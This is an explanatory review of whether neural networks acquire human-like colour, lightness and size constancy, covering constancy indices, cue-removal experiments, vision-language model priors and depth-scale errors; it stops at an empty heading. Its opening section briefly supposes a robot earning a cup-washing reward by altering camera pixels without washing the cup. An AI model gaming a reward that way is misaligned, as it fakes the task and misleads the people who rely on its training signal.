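# Do neural networks acquire human-like perceptual constancies, and why it matters for reward targets

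## What are perceptual constancies, and how are they measured?

Perceptual constancy is the ability to see an object's color, size, shape or identity as stable while the light that reaches the eye from it changes. Suppose a man watches a friend carry a white cup from a window to a table with a lamp on it. The cup reflects bluish daylight at the window and weaker, more orange light under the lamp. As it crosses the room, its image on the man's retina shrinks and tilts, and an elbow briefly hides the cup. He still sees one white cup of one size. Psychologists have studied how people do this for more than a century. More recently, researchers have studied the same question in artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn to process images by adjusting many internal connections to fit examples.

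The *proximal stimulus* is whatever reaches the sensor, such as the pattern of light on a retina or the pixel values of a camera. A *distal property* is a property of the thing in the world that caused the stimulus, such as a cup's real size or its reflectance, the fraction of light its surface reflects at each wavelength. Constancy is a stable response to a distal property while the proximal stimulus varies.

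The difference matters for reward functions, the rules that score an artificial agent's behavior during training so that it learns to do whatever scores well. If the reward for washing a cup depends on the camera's pixels rather than on the cup itself, a robot can earn it without washing the cup by changing what the camera shows.

### Why the stimulus does not settle what is there

At each wavelength, the amount of light that leaves a matte surface is the amount that falls on it multiplied by the share it reflects. A surface that reflects 80% of 50 units of light sends 40 units to the eye, and so does one that reflects 40% of 100 units. A white cup in dim light can therefore send the eye the same amount of light as a gray cup in bright light, and that amount alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Size is ambiguous in the same way. A ring that takes up 4.28 degrees of the visual field could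 be 15 centimeters wide and 2 meters away, or 45 centimeters wide and 6 meters away.

*Color constancy in real-world settings* (Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj, 2024) describes color perception as an "ill-posed" problem, one with more unknowns than the data can determine. The eye makes the problem harder by reducing a continuous spectrum to three numbers, the responses of its three kinds of cone cell. Two physically different surfaces, which color scientists call metamers, can therefore match under one lamp and differ under another. In theory the resulting ambiguity is very large, but *Rethinking Colour Constancy* (Logvinenko, Funt and colleagues, 2015) found that people in a color-matching experiment did much better than its size would suggest.

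Part of the reason may be that metamers, surfaces that match in color under one light but differ under another, are rare. Gegenfurtner and colleagues compared the colors of 17 everyday objects with 11,302 measured surface spectra and found fewer than six metamers per object on average, and none for eight of the objects. A visual system can therefore be right most of the time by relying on regularities, such as that the brightest patch in a room is probably white or that the colors of a whole scene average to gray. A network would have to learn such regularities from its training images, and we should expect it to make errors where they don't hold.

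Four constancies come up again and again in the research.

- **Color constancy** is the ability to see a surface's color as stable while the light falling on it changes. The cup stays white under the lamp.
- **Size constancy** is the ability to see an object's size as stable while its image grows or shrinks with distance, which requires some use of how far away the object is.
- **Shape constancy** is the ability to see an object's shape as stable while its outline changes with the angle of view. The rim of the cup looks round, though it nearly always casts an ellipse.
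- **Object constancy** is the ability to recognize a thing as the same thing through changes of viewpoint, distance and light, or while something else partly hides it.

### Constancy and invariance

It is tempting to say that a network has color constancy if its output stays the same when the light changes. That is only half of what the word means. *Invariance* is an unchanged output under some change of input, whether or not the output tracks anything in the world. A network that outputs the number 7 for every image is invariant to lighting, distance, viewpoint and everything else, and its output carries no information about any scene. Constancy requires in addition that the output move when the distal property moves: the same cup under two lamps should give the same answer, and a white cup and a gray cup under one lamp should give different ones. (Whether a system that passes both tests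 thereby represents the cup is a further question, on which philosophers disagree.)

Networks can learn the empty kind of invariance in ordinary training. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) describes a network trained to predict the surface color at every pixel of an image. Most pixels in natural images are close to gray, so a network that minimizes plain squared error can score well by predicting washed-out colors everywhere. The researchers had to add a penalty for errors on saturated colors to prevent this.

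### The constancy index

To put a number on color constancy, experimenters ask people what they take to be a match. In the virtual-reality task that Heidari-Gorji and colleagues describe, participants memorized a gray lizard under neutral light. They then spent a minute adapting to one of five lights (neutral, blue, yellow, red or green) and had to pick out the lizard they remembered from a group of five. One of the five, R, had the same surface as the original, so under a colored light it sent different light to the eye. Another, T, had a different surface, which under the new light sent the eye just what the original had sent before. Two more lizards lay between T and R in color, and the fifth lay beyond R. From thirty such choices the experimenters estimated each person's match, the point on the line through T and R that corresponded to the remembered lizard. The index is

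constancy index = |T − match| / |T − R|

where each difference is a distance in a color space in which equal steps look about equally large. Someone who goes by the light reaching the eye matches at T and scores 0%. Someone who goes by the surface matches at R and scores 100%. Suppose T and R lie 20 units apart and the match falls 15 units from T in the direction of R. Then the index is 15/20, or 75%: the observer has discounted three quarters of the change in the light. A match 22 units from T would score 110%, which means that the observer has corrected too much. Such scores do occur.

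Results from different laboratories are harder to compare than they look, because researchers use the same name for more than one calculation. A common variant measures how far the match lies from R in any direction, divides by the distance from T to R, and subtracts the result from one, so random memory errors count as failures of constancy. Gegenfurtner and colleagues simulated observers with perfect constancy and realistic memory noise, about 5 units against a typical light shift of 24, and these observers averaged only about 80% on this variant. The alternative, the Brunswick ratio, first projects the match onto the line between T and R, which removes sideways errors. The same simulated observers then scored close to 100%, but a match far to the side of the line can still score well.

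### How constant is human vision?

Human constancy is partial, and it is stronger when the observer has more cues. Laboratory estimates for color constancy have ranged from 15% to 80%. The low figures come mostly from experiments with flat patches on small screens, where people compared two regions under two different simulated lights.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues measured color constancy in an ordinary office. They asked 16 people to bring in a familiar object, took the object away, and had each owner choose its color from 1,600 printed chips. Over several weeks, they used colored filters on the window to change the daylight from session to session. The mean constancy index was 94% and the median was 99%. In half of the cases, people chose the same chip they had chosen under neutral daylight, and in nine out of ten they chose that chip or a neighboring one. They did about as well as their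 memory for the colors would have allowed.

In the older matching experiments, constancy also depended on the instructions. It was low when experimenters asked people to make two patches *appear* the same, and higher when they asked people to make the patches look as if they were cut from the same paper. The first request is closer to a question about the proximal stimulus, while the second is about the distal property. People can evidently answer either one to some degree, so a constancy score reflects the task as well as the observer.

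*The size-distance scaling of real objects and afterimages* (Millard, Sperandio and Chouinard, 2025) measured size constancy by showing 20 people a ring on a screen at ten distances between 2 and 6 meters. The ring was scaled so that its image on the retina stayed the same size, and each person then adjusted a second ring to match the size they had seen. The score measures error, so unlike with the constancy index, 0% means perfect constancy and 100% means complete breakdown. The error averaged 17% with both eyes open in a lit room, 21% with one eye covered and 40% in darkness. The classic experiment of this kind, by Holway and Boring (1941), found errors of 7%, 19% and 92% in the corresponding conditions. The results differ most in darkness, where the 1941 experiment removed more of the remaining cues.

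Size constancy in flat pictures reaches only 10–45% of its real-world strength, according to a review that *Does Vergence Affect Perceived Size?* cites. Flat pictures lack the information that two eyes or a moving head would provide in a real scene. This is relevant to vision networks because most tests of them use flat pictures.

Shape constancy is also imperfect. In a typical test, from *What contributes to our perception of the Shepard Tabletop Illusion?*, people look through a peephole at a glowing 5-centimeter square set at various tilts inside a dark box, and experimenters measure how much its perceived shape changes with the tilt. *How small changes to one eye's retinal image* concludes from a long line of such research that there is little evidence for perfect constancy under any particular viewing conditions. *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception* argues instead that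 shape constancy almost never fails for everyday objects. It does fail for bent wires and paperclips, so the choice of test objects can evidently decide the result. The paper attributes these failures to vision's reliance on symmetry, which most real objects have and a crumpled wire lacks.

Some researchers doubt that these scores measure seeing. *Minimal theory of 3D vision* argues that the partial depth constancy reported in the literature is a learned correction in judgment. People draw railway tracks as converging lines, but that doesn't mean they see the lines on the paper as parallel. This objection is hard to rule out for humans, and the effect of instructions gives it some support. It applies less to networks, where there is no visual experience to appeal to and experimenters have only the outputs and internal activity to work with.

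### Other measures

Most networks cannot adjust a color patch or turn a knob, so researchers use several other methods. The simplest is the *odd-one-out task*. Each trial shows two views of one object and one view of another, and the observer picks the different object. Random guessing is correct 33% of the time. The task needs no words or training, and both people and networks can do it. To test a network, the experimenter records its internal activity for each image as a list of numbers, then counts the image whose list is least like the other two as the network's choice. The objects must be chosen carefully, because if the odd object also differs in overall color or texture, a system can succeed without any grasp of shape.

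A second method is to read a property out of the network. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolbox of 30 classic vision experiments for testing networks. In its version of the method, the experimenter freezes the network, attaches a small decoder network to one of its layers, and trains only the decoder to report a property such as the size of a circle. The experimenter then tests the decoder on a new kind of image. To test for the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks bigger among small circles than among large ones, Biscione and colleagues train the decoder on scrambled versions of the figure and then show it the intact one. For constancy, one might train the decoder on cups in daylight and test it on cups in lamplight. Success shows that the network's activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

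Experimenters can also compare distances between a network's activity patterns without using a decoder. If a layer has color constancy, its activity for a white cup in daylight should be closer to its activity for the same cup in lamplight than to its activity for a gray cup in daylight. This method works on objects that the network was not trained on and has no label for, but it leaves experimenters many choices, such as which layer to report. Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on nine of their experiments and reported the layer with the largest effect for each network. They warn that results often varied considerably between layers, and that some of the resemblances to human vision did not hold up on closer analysis.

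The remaining measures compare a network's behavior with people's, trial by trial or condition by condition. They can test, for example, whether both fail on the same images, or whether the images that people answer slowly are also the ones on which the network's internal distances are small. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. The concordance coefficient is stricter because it is also lower when the network's scores are all too high or all too low. Since people do not agree perfectly with one another, careful studies divide the result by the level of agreement among people, so that 1.0 means the network is as close to the average person as another person is.

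### Three findings that are easy to run together

A study may find that a network is accurate, that it makes the same kinds of errors as people, or that it uses the same cues as people. Headlines about human-like vision tend to treat these as one finding, though each can be true without the next.

High accuracy on a task doesn't show that a network has learned the concept being tested. Funke, Borowski and colleagues, in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), trained a network to tell whether a line drawing contained a closed outline. It reached 99.95% accuracy, while people reached 88% on the same kind of image. When the experimenters changed the color or thickness of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, though people did as well with white lines as with black. A second network, which could only use patches 33 pixels across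 and so could never follow a whole outline, still scored close to 90%, because short loose ends occurred only in the open outlines. The first network seems to have relied on a different cue. Even two systems with identical overall accuracy may get different items wrong, a possibility that *Can you hear me now?* (2020) raises for both vision and hearing.

Shared errors are better evidence, but they do not establish a shared mechanism. One network reproduced the rotating snakes illusion, a still picture whose rings seem to turn. In people the illusion depends on small eye movements or blinks. The network has neither, so, as Funke and colleagues point out, the cause must be different. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues borrow the example of a digital clock, which predicts the reading of a mechanical clock perfectly but has no gears.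 They argue that much of the evidence for human-like networks likewise shows only that the networks predict human responses to large collections of photographs. Shape, texture and background vary together in these photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a person who relies on shape.

As a remedy, Bowers and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that change a single cue and compare the effect on people and networks. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues did this for color. People rely on the colors immediately around an object, the brightest region of the scene and the scene's average color, so the researchers disabled these cues one at a time. When they recolored the surroundings to cancel the shift in the scene's average color, constancy indoors fell by 76 points in people and 87 in the network. Across all conditions, the network's agreement with people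 was 0.76 on the scale where 1.0 is human agreement. The best of the older color-correction formulas reached about 0.57, even though several matched the network's average constancy.

That is fairly strong evidence that people and the network rely on the same cues, with one exception. When the experimenters shifted the average by adding colored objects to the outdoor scene, people lost 14 points and the network lost 64. The researchers attribute some of this to the index, which becomes erratic when a network's estimates for the five lizards bunch together. But bunched estimates are a step toward the empty invariance of the network that always outputs 7, so the network's drop can't be dismissed entirely as a flaw in the index.

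### Traps in comparing people with machines

A system that has learned that bananas are yellow can answer "yellow" for a photograph of a banana under blue light without discounting the light. This risk is greatest for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, because they have learned so many such facts. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) therefore recolored ordinary objects and asked three models about both the pictured color and the usual one. Shown a blue strawberry, for example, a model was asked "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" The models were right more than 80% of the time on the first question but only 38% to 47% of the time on the second, because the color in the picture biased their answers. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses a similar pair of questions, about the color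 "here" and the color "usually", and analyzes only the images on which a model gets both right.

Recoloring an object prevents a model from relying on memory of its usual color, but it does not by itself test constancy. A model that answers "blue" for a blue strawberry in neutral light may only be reporting the color of the pixels. Testing constancy would require showing the blue strawberry under an orange lamp.

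Human constancy also involves memory. *Familiar size affects the perceived size and distance of real objects* reports that when people viewed everyday objects with one eye through a pinhole, with almost no cues to distance, the objects' usual size influenced their judgments. The largest effect was 1.5 centimeters, for objects whose usual sizes differ by 4.1 centimeters. To test whether a network works as people do, an experimenter should therefore measure how much both people and the network rely on memory.

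Famous test images bring a related problem, because a model trained on the web has very likely seen the classic illusions along with their correct answers. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 27 well-known illusions so that the correct answer to each was reversed. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scored 91.7% on the originals and 4.5% on the altered versions. Memorized answers explain only part of that drop. On matched pictures without the illusion pattern, the same kind of alteration lowered the model's score from 96.6% to 52.2%, so some of the altered differences were probably hard for it to see. For some other models, Sun and colleagues blame weak visual processing more than memory.

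The last problem is that people and networks may not face equivalent tasks. People bring a lifetime of visual experience to an experiment, while a network may have trained only on the experimenter's images. People may also see each image for only a fraction of a second, a limit with no equivalent in a network that processes each image in a single pass. A difference in scores can therefore reflect the conditions rather than ability. Funke and colleagues found that one published difference in object recognition disappeared when they tested people and networks under more comparable conditions. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues matched conditions more closely than most, giving their network the same rendered scenes and the same choice among five lizards that people had faced. But they had first tuned part of the network on the undisturbed versions of those scenes, together with the true surface colors,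 which participants never saw.

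## Do networks see surface color under changing light?

Networks can learn to see surface color under changing light when researchers train them to do it. It is less clear whether they learn this when trained for something else, because most tests of such networks have measured only half of the ability.

### The problem and three cues

A sensor such as a cone cell adds up the light that reaches it across the spectrum, giving more weight to the wavelengths it is most sensitive to. Its response to a matte surface is therefore

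response = sum over all wavelengths of (illumination × reflectance × sensitivity)

and the observer gets only the totals. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that light has just two bands, red and blue. A gray cup reflects half of each. Under a reddish lamp that gives 150 units of red and 50 of blue, it sends 75 units of red and 25 of blue to the eye. A reddish cup that reflects 75% of the red and 25% of the blue sends exactly the same light under a neutral lamp that gives 100 units of each.

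To tell the cups apart, an observer has to use the rest of the scene. Psychologists think that people rely mainly on three cues.

- **Local surround.** The lamp multiplies the light from the cup and from the table under it by the same factor, so the lamp cancels out when the observer compares the two. If the table reflects 40% of both bands, the gray cup sends 1.25 times as much light as the table in each band, whatever the lamp. The reddish cup sends about 1.9 times as much red as the table and 0.6 times as much blue.
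- **Brightest region.** A white surface reflects nearly all the light that falls on it. If the brightest patch in the scene is white, its color is close to the color of the lamp.
- **Scene average.** If the surfaces in a scene average out to gray, the average color of the image is the color of the lamp.

Each cue depends on an assumption that can fail. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues tested a formula that uses only the scene's average color. They applied it to a landscape full of grass and trees, which pull the average toward green. The formula's constancy index was about 120% under green and yellow lights and less than 15% under blue and red ones.

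### Networks trained to name the surface

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, rendered pictures of a simple room with one lamp, six colored patches on the back wall and an object floating in the middle. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and one of 1,600 surfaces copied from the Munsell chips, a standard set of color samples. The light was one of 279 natural illuminations. The network had to name the chip, which it could not do from pixel color alone because a change of light often moved a color further than the distance between neighboring chips. Neighboring chips lie about 7 units apart on a standard scale of color difference, and the lights had a standard deviation of about 8.5 units.

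The researchers trained ten copies of a small network on this varied light and another ten on the same kind of scene under one neutral daylight. On new images of the kind they had trained on, the varied-light networks named 76% of the chips correctly and the fixed-light networks 86%, where guessing would give 0.06%. The researchers then tested both groups under four lights that were new to them. The networks trained on varied light named the typical chip correctly 80% of the time, and on three quarters of the images their constancy index was above 83%, which is near the top of the range measured in people. The networks trained on fixed light almost never named the right chip. Most of their index scores were negative, which can happen because this version of the index counts color errors in every direction. In these networks, learning to name colors produced constancy only when the light varied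 during training.

The researchers removed or altered cues to find out what the network's constancy depended on. Without the six patches on the wall, the median index fell from 100% to 62%. When the patches instead had the colors they would have had in neutral daylight, and so conflicted with the rest of the room, the index fell to 22%. When the researchers cut out the object and pasted it into a room lit by neutral daylight, the index dropped below zero, and the errors were as large as those of the networks trained on fixed light. No observer could have done well on this last test, because nothing else in the picture showed what light had fallen on the object. But the result shows that the network had been comparing the object with its surroundings, as people do.

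However, the ten copies did not all use the surroundings in the same way, even though they had the same design and training images and differed only in random details such as their starting values. Removing the patches lowered one copy's accuracy by about 20 points and another's by 60. Covering only the red patch lowered one copy's accuracy by 22 points and another's by about 2.

The networks also had a bias that resembles a human one. They scored 86% under a yellow test light and 64% under a red one, although the two lights were equally far from neutral. People are less likely to notice when light shifts between blue and yellow, the direction in which daylight varies most, which suggests that they compensate better for such changes. The training lights also varied mostly in that direction, and the red test light was the furthest from any of them. The networks' bias therefore probably came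 from their training set, and Flachot and colleagues suggest that the human bias similarly comes from experience of daylight.

Larger networks did better still. The researchers trained several standard designs, including ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with shortcuts between its layers, and a much smaller ResNet. All of them had a median constancy index of 100%, even when the patches were missing or wrong, so they must have used other parts of the room. Yet they organized colors differently from people. The researchers measured how similar each network's activity was for every pair of chips, and compared the resulting map with the Munsell system, which arranges colors by hue, lightness and saturation as people judge them. The map from the earlier, smaller network accounted for 91% of the Munsell arrangement at its best layer, while none of the other designs got above 53%. Training did not specify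 which colors were alike, so the smaller network developed its human-like arrangement without being taught it. The other networks achieved better constancy without that arrangement.

### Do networks and people use the same cues?

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues tested this with the lizard-matching task. In the main experiment, ten people did the task in a virtual office and ten in a virtual landscape, each under five different lights. The researchers gave their network images of the same scenes, and it predicted the surface color of each lizard. They defined its choice as the point along the range of lizards where its prediction would have been closest to gray, the color people had been asked to remember.

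They then disabled the cues one at a time. To disable the local surround, they placed the lizards on a leaf that sent the same light to the eye under every lamp. For the brightest region, they added a bright object that always looked neutral. They disturbed the scene average in two ways, by adding floating colored balls and by recoloring the surfaces already there. The table shows the resulting change in the constancy index, in points.

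| Cue disabled | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local surround | −24 | −17 | −14 | −16 |
| Brightest region | −8 | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| Scene average, by adding objects | −23 | −37 | −14 | −64 |
| Scene average, by recoloring surfaces | −76 | −87 | −73 | −78 |

Recoloring the surfaces did the most damage to both people and the network, and the losses from the local surround were similar. This is the pattern behind the network's high agreement score (0.76, against about 0.57 for the best older formula). An ordinary correlation across all conditions is less flattering, at 0.55 for the network and 0.46 for the best older formula. (A concordance score can't exceed the correlation for the same numbers, so the two figures must group the conditions differently.)

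Both figures average over the conditions, which hides the large outdoor mismatch for added objects. The index's instability may not fully explain this mismatch. One of the older formulas, a compromise between the scene average and the brightest region, lost 75 points in the same condition. Perhaps the network includes the floating balls in its average while people largely ignore them, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

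We can learn little about the network from the row for the brightest region, because the bright object took up a small part of the scene and was missing from many of the test images.

A second experiment tested the local surround cue in more detail, with 16 people and leaves of four colors. Disabling the cue impaired people's performance mainly when the light's color was opposed to the leaf's, as with yellow light on a purple leaf. The network showed the same pattern outdoors but was largely unaffected indoors, so even for this cue, how well the network matches people depends on the scene.

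These networks also resemble people in that neither seems to achieve constancy by working out the color of the lamp and removing it from the whole image. People probably don't work this way, because they are often poor at judging the lamp's color even when they judge surfaces well. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues' network predicts surface colors directly, and it agreed with people much better than a network designed to correct photographs taken under mixed lighting. In the Munsell experiments, Flachot and colleagues calculated how well an algorithm would do if it knew the lamp's color exactly and corrected the whole image for it. Its median index was 65%, well below the trained networks, because light reflected between the walls and the object varies from place to place.

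### Lightness and illusions

A later paper, *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy* (Flachot, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger difference between people and a network in an experiment on shades of gray. The experiment used a rendered room full of simple shapes, with one gray patch in the shadow of a large sphere and another in direct light. People adjusted the lit patch until it looked the same shade as the shaded one. The network estimated the reflectance of both patches, and its match was the setting at which the two estimates were equal. On a version of the constancy index for grays, the seven people in the analysis averaged 32% and the network 79%.

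The researchers then removed the cue from the local surround by changing the cube under the lit patch so that it sent the eye the same amount of light as the cube under the shaded one. People fell to 9%, and the network was unaffected. Removing the shadows from the floor made the network much worse, but people did about as well as before. Several participants said afterward that they hadn't noticed that shadows were sometimes missing.

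The network had learned a better method than people use, at least for these scenes. In a simple room with sharp shadows, a shadow reliably shows how much light falls on a surface, and the network had trained on over 100,000 rendered scenes with the correct reflectance given for every pixel. People aren't given the correct reflectance, and they use contrast for many tasks besides judging grays. Together with the results for color, this suggests that training a network to recover reflectance doesn't generally make it use the cues people use. The cues it learns depend on which ones are reliable in its training images.

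Some of those cues may exist only in rendered images. Ray tracing, a popular way to render realistic images, leaves more speckle in dimly lit areas. When the researchers trained and tested the same network design on ray-traced images, its score rose to 97%. When speckle was the only remaining clue to the lighting, the network scored 7% and people scored zero. The Munsell networks had also trained on images from a physically based renderer, but speckle on the object can't explain their success, because pasting the object into a neutral room eliminated their constancy.

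Illusions can also help test whether networks and people share a mechanism. In a typical lightness illusion, two identical gray patches look different because one has a dark background and the other a light one. We would expect this mistake from an observer who uses the background to discount the lighting. *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?* describes small networks that came to show several such illusions as they were trained to recover reflectance. The illusions grew stronger as the networks' errors on the training task fell, which supports the idea that they are a by-product of learning constancy. But a network that shares an illusion with people may still achieve constancy differently. Flachot and colleagues note that a network much like theirs also shows several classic illusions, and theirs relied mostly on shadows where people relied on contrast.

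### Surface color in real photographs

All of these networks worked on rendered scenes. Photographs are harder, as Woo (2026) found in *Albedo Drift*. Woo tested current models that split a photograph into a picture of the lighting and a picture of the surfaces, called the albedo. The models were given photographs of 30 scenes, each taken under several lights, and Woo measured how much the predicted albedo changed relative to the photographs. A perfect model would score 0, and one that returned the photograph unchanged would score 1. The models scored between 0.19 and 0.44 on the photographs, and between 0.30 and 0.81 on rendered indoor scenes.

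A low score isn't enough, because a model that returns a uniform gray picture also scores 0. Woo found that models given extra training to produce the same albedo for the same scene under different lights became more stable, but mostly by washing out the differences between surfaces. Across 19 versions of the models and simple filters, the more stable versions tended to be further from the true albedo, with a rank correlation of −0.82. When Woo first adjusted every prediction to have the same contrast, the more stable versions tended to be closer to the true albedo (0.79).

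Measuring only stability also misses most of the models' error. On the rendered scenes, only 3% to 16% of the published models' error changed with the light. The rest stayed the same under both lights tested, so a model can judge a surface's color consistently and still be wrong.

### Networks trained for something else

The networks discussed so far were all trained to estimate surface color or to separate surface from light. Most vision networks in use are trained for other tasks, such as naming objects or matching pictures to captions. If constancy develops as a by-product of general visual skill, these networks should have it too.

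Early object-recognition networks performed poorly when the color of the light changed. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) took photographs with known labels and added the color casts that a camera produces when it misjudges the lighting. Six standard networks lost 10 to 11 points of accuracy, while two networks that label every region of a scene lost 2 to 3 points. Afifi and Brown point out that people tend to discard photographs with strong color casts, so collections taken from the web contain few of them. The camera has already done much of the correction for lighting in these pictures, which leaves a network few examples from which to learn color constancy.

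Newer networks can be much more stable when the light changes. *CANDLE* (Jian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three networks on ten pairs of photographs, each pair showing one scene in strongly colored light and in plain light. The internal activity of DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, changed least. Activity changed considerably more in CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and in ResNet-50, which was trained to recognize objects. *PI-Light* (2026) gives a small example for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. DINOv2's activity for one scene under different lights had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. The similarity fell to 0.90 when the light stayed the same but the scene's texture was degraded.

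This is evidence of invariance but not yet of constancy, because these networks may not keep different surface colors apart. Networks that learn without labels commonly train on pairs made by altering one picture, often by randomly changing its colors, and they learn to respond to both versions alike. That makes them less sensitive to the color of the light, but perhaps also to the color of the surface.

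In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) measured how much color eleven networks retain from pictures of Munsell chips and from natural images. Masked autoencoders, which train by filling in hidden parts of a picture, best matched human color categories after allowing for plain differences in color. They scored up to 0.47, and no other network scored above 0.28. In natural images, networks trained with captions retained the main object's color most accurately, and did so 12 to 14 points more accurately than the background's color. For masked autoencoders, that difference was 2 points or less.

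The ranking depends on the measure, though. According to a survey in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026), only CLIP models closely matched people's judgments of color similarity in a comparison of 16 networks. Igali and Shamoi also did not vary the color of the light. DINOv3's stability and the masked autoencoders' color information were therefore found in separate experiments on different networks, and neither result shows constancy.

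One small experiment comes closer to testing how such networks interpret light. The Dress is a photograph that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold, apparently because they make different assumptions about the lighting. *Discontinuous Prior-Mode Sections and the Geometry of Ambiguity in Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (2026) tracked the internal activity of four networks as the photograph gradually changed. In CLIP and DINOv2, the activity changed direction sharply in the range where people's perception flips, but not for a control picture. A masked autoencoder showed the weakest response. The experiment used only one photograph, and a sharp change in activity could have other causes, so the result doesn't establish that CLIP and DINOv2 switch between two interpretations of the light.

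The clearest evidence that constancy can arise without color labels comes from a much simpler setting. *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy* (Ernst, López and colleagues, 2024) trained a small network on image sequences of a cube under rapidly changing colored spotlights. There were 50 cubes, identical except for their color. The network learned to give similar outputs for consecutive images, which showed the same cube in different light, and different outputs for the other images in each batch. The second requirement kept it from giving the same output for everything. A simple classifier, trained afterward to identify the cube from the network's activity, did better than one that worked from the raw pixels and better than a network of the same design trained on the correct labels.

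The network had no labels, but its training still gave it strong hints because consecutive images always showed the same cube, and the cubes differed only in color. *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) describes a similar case with realistic scenes. A picture of stable surface colors could be recovered from a network trained only to change the lighting in pictures. In side-by-side examples, these colors varied less under extreme lighting than those from a model trained on the correct surface colors.

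Ernst and colleagues also trained the same network on evenly lit cubes whose colors they changed at random, as standard training without labels does, instead of changing the lights. This network did better than chance but clearly worse than the one that had seen real changes of light. Random recoloring changes the whole picture by one rule, whereas a colored spotlight falls differently on each side of the cube and on the gray floor beside it. The floor reveals the color of the light, which a network needs to recover the color of the cube.

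## Do networks judge size independently of distance?

Current networks usually estimate distances from a single photograph well. When they fail badly, they most often get the overall scale of the scene wrong, which makes every object too big or too small. Most of the evidence comes from networks that estimate distance rather than size, so we have to infer how networks judge size.

### The geometry

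The height of an object's image depends on three things:

h = fH / Z

Here h is the height of the image in pixels, H is the object's real height, Z is its distance, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels, which sets how much the lens magnifies. If f is 1,000, an object 1.5 meters tall and 15 meters away appears 1,000 × 1.5 / 15 = 100 pixels tall, and so does an object 0.75 meters tall and 7.5 meters away. The lens adds another ambiguity. If f is 2,000, the taller object appears 200 pixels tall at 15 meters, just as it would at 7.5 meters with the original lens.

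People use the rest of the scene to resolve the ambiguity. Parallel lines converge with distance, textures look finer, and near objects hide far ones. Familiar size also helps: if cars are about 1.5 meters tall, a car that fills 100 pixels must be about 15 meters away. Another cue is the point where an object touches the ground. For a camera at height Y above flat ground,

Z = fY / y

where y is the number of pixels from the horizon down to the point of contact. If the camera is 1.5 meters up and a car's tires meet the road 100 pixels below the horizon, the car is 15 meters away. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, cite an experiment with prism glasses in which people judged distance by how far an object lay below their eye level.

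Human size constancy weakens without such cues, as it did in darkness in the ring experiment by Millard and colleagues.

### A network that relied on the road

MonoDepth is a 2017 network that estimates distance from a single image and was trained on pictures taken from a moving car. To test which cues it had learned, Van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of some pictures and pasted them into others, changing their size, vertical position or both to match distances one to three times the original. When both changed, MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct distance. When only the position changed, the estimates still followed the distance but were slightly too large and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimated distance did not change.

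MonoDepth was evidently using the ground-contact rule. It even gave plausible distances for black triangles pasted onto the road, apparently based on their lowest points. It did not detect a pasted refrigerator and a dog until the researchers drew a shadow under them, like the one under nearly every car in the training pictures.

The rule works on a road because the camera stays at one height, the ground is mostly flat and the horizon hardly moves. It fails for a cup on a shelf, a hanging lamp or a camera on a drone. Even a small camera tilt causes errors. When the researchers cropped the pictures to imitate tilts of 2 to 3 degrees, the horizon implied by MonoDepth's estimates moved only 71% as far as the real one. If the camera in the example above tilted up enough to move the scene down by 30 pixels, such a network would leave about 9 pixels uncorrected and place the car at 13.8 meters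 instead of 15. These results come from one network and one set of road scenes, and newer networks have trained on far more varied pictures.

### How newer networks recover scale

A network that must work with any camera can't learn one fixed camera height and focal length. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 recent designs, which deal with the camera in different ways. Metric3D v2 needs the user to supply the focal length. Depth Pro estimates the camera's field of view from the picture. MoGe-2 predicts the scene's shape and scale separately, then works out which focal length fits the shape. UniDepthV2 predicts the direction from which light reached each pixel and uses those directions to estimate depth.

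Most of the 11 build on DINOv2 or DINOv3, which were trained without labels and appeared in the tests of surface color. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports that DINO features useful for depth respond to perspective lines, soft shadows and changes in texture. Newer networks therefore have more depth cues available than the position of a car's tires.

Jiang and colleagues tested the 11 designs on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes. They counted a photograph as a failure if the network's distance estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for fewer than half of the pixels. The best network failed on 7.7% of the photographs, averaged over seven collections. In 79% of all failures, the network got the layout of the scene right and only the scale wrong. When the researchers multiplied all the estimated distances in each failed photograph by the best single number for that photograph,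 98% of the failures disappeared.

In one of the collections, a robot arm filmed the same tables twice, once with objects on them and once empty. Adding the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 networks. A likely reason is that the networks used the objects' familiar sizes to judge scale, but the objects also added texture and edges, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

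Training on more pictures may not solve the problem entirely, since a photograph of a blank wall looks much the same from 1 meter as from 5. According to *DfD-GS* (2026), networks still infer absolute distance largely from regularities in their training data. Some researchers therefore supply extra information. *DfD-GS* uses the blur of out-of-focus objects, and *Language as Prior, Vision as Calibration* (2026) uses a caption to narrow the range of plausible scales.

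### The zoom test

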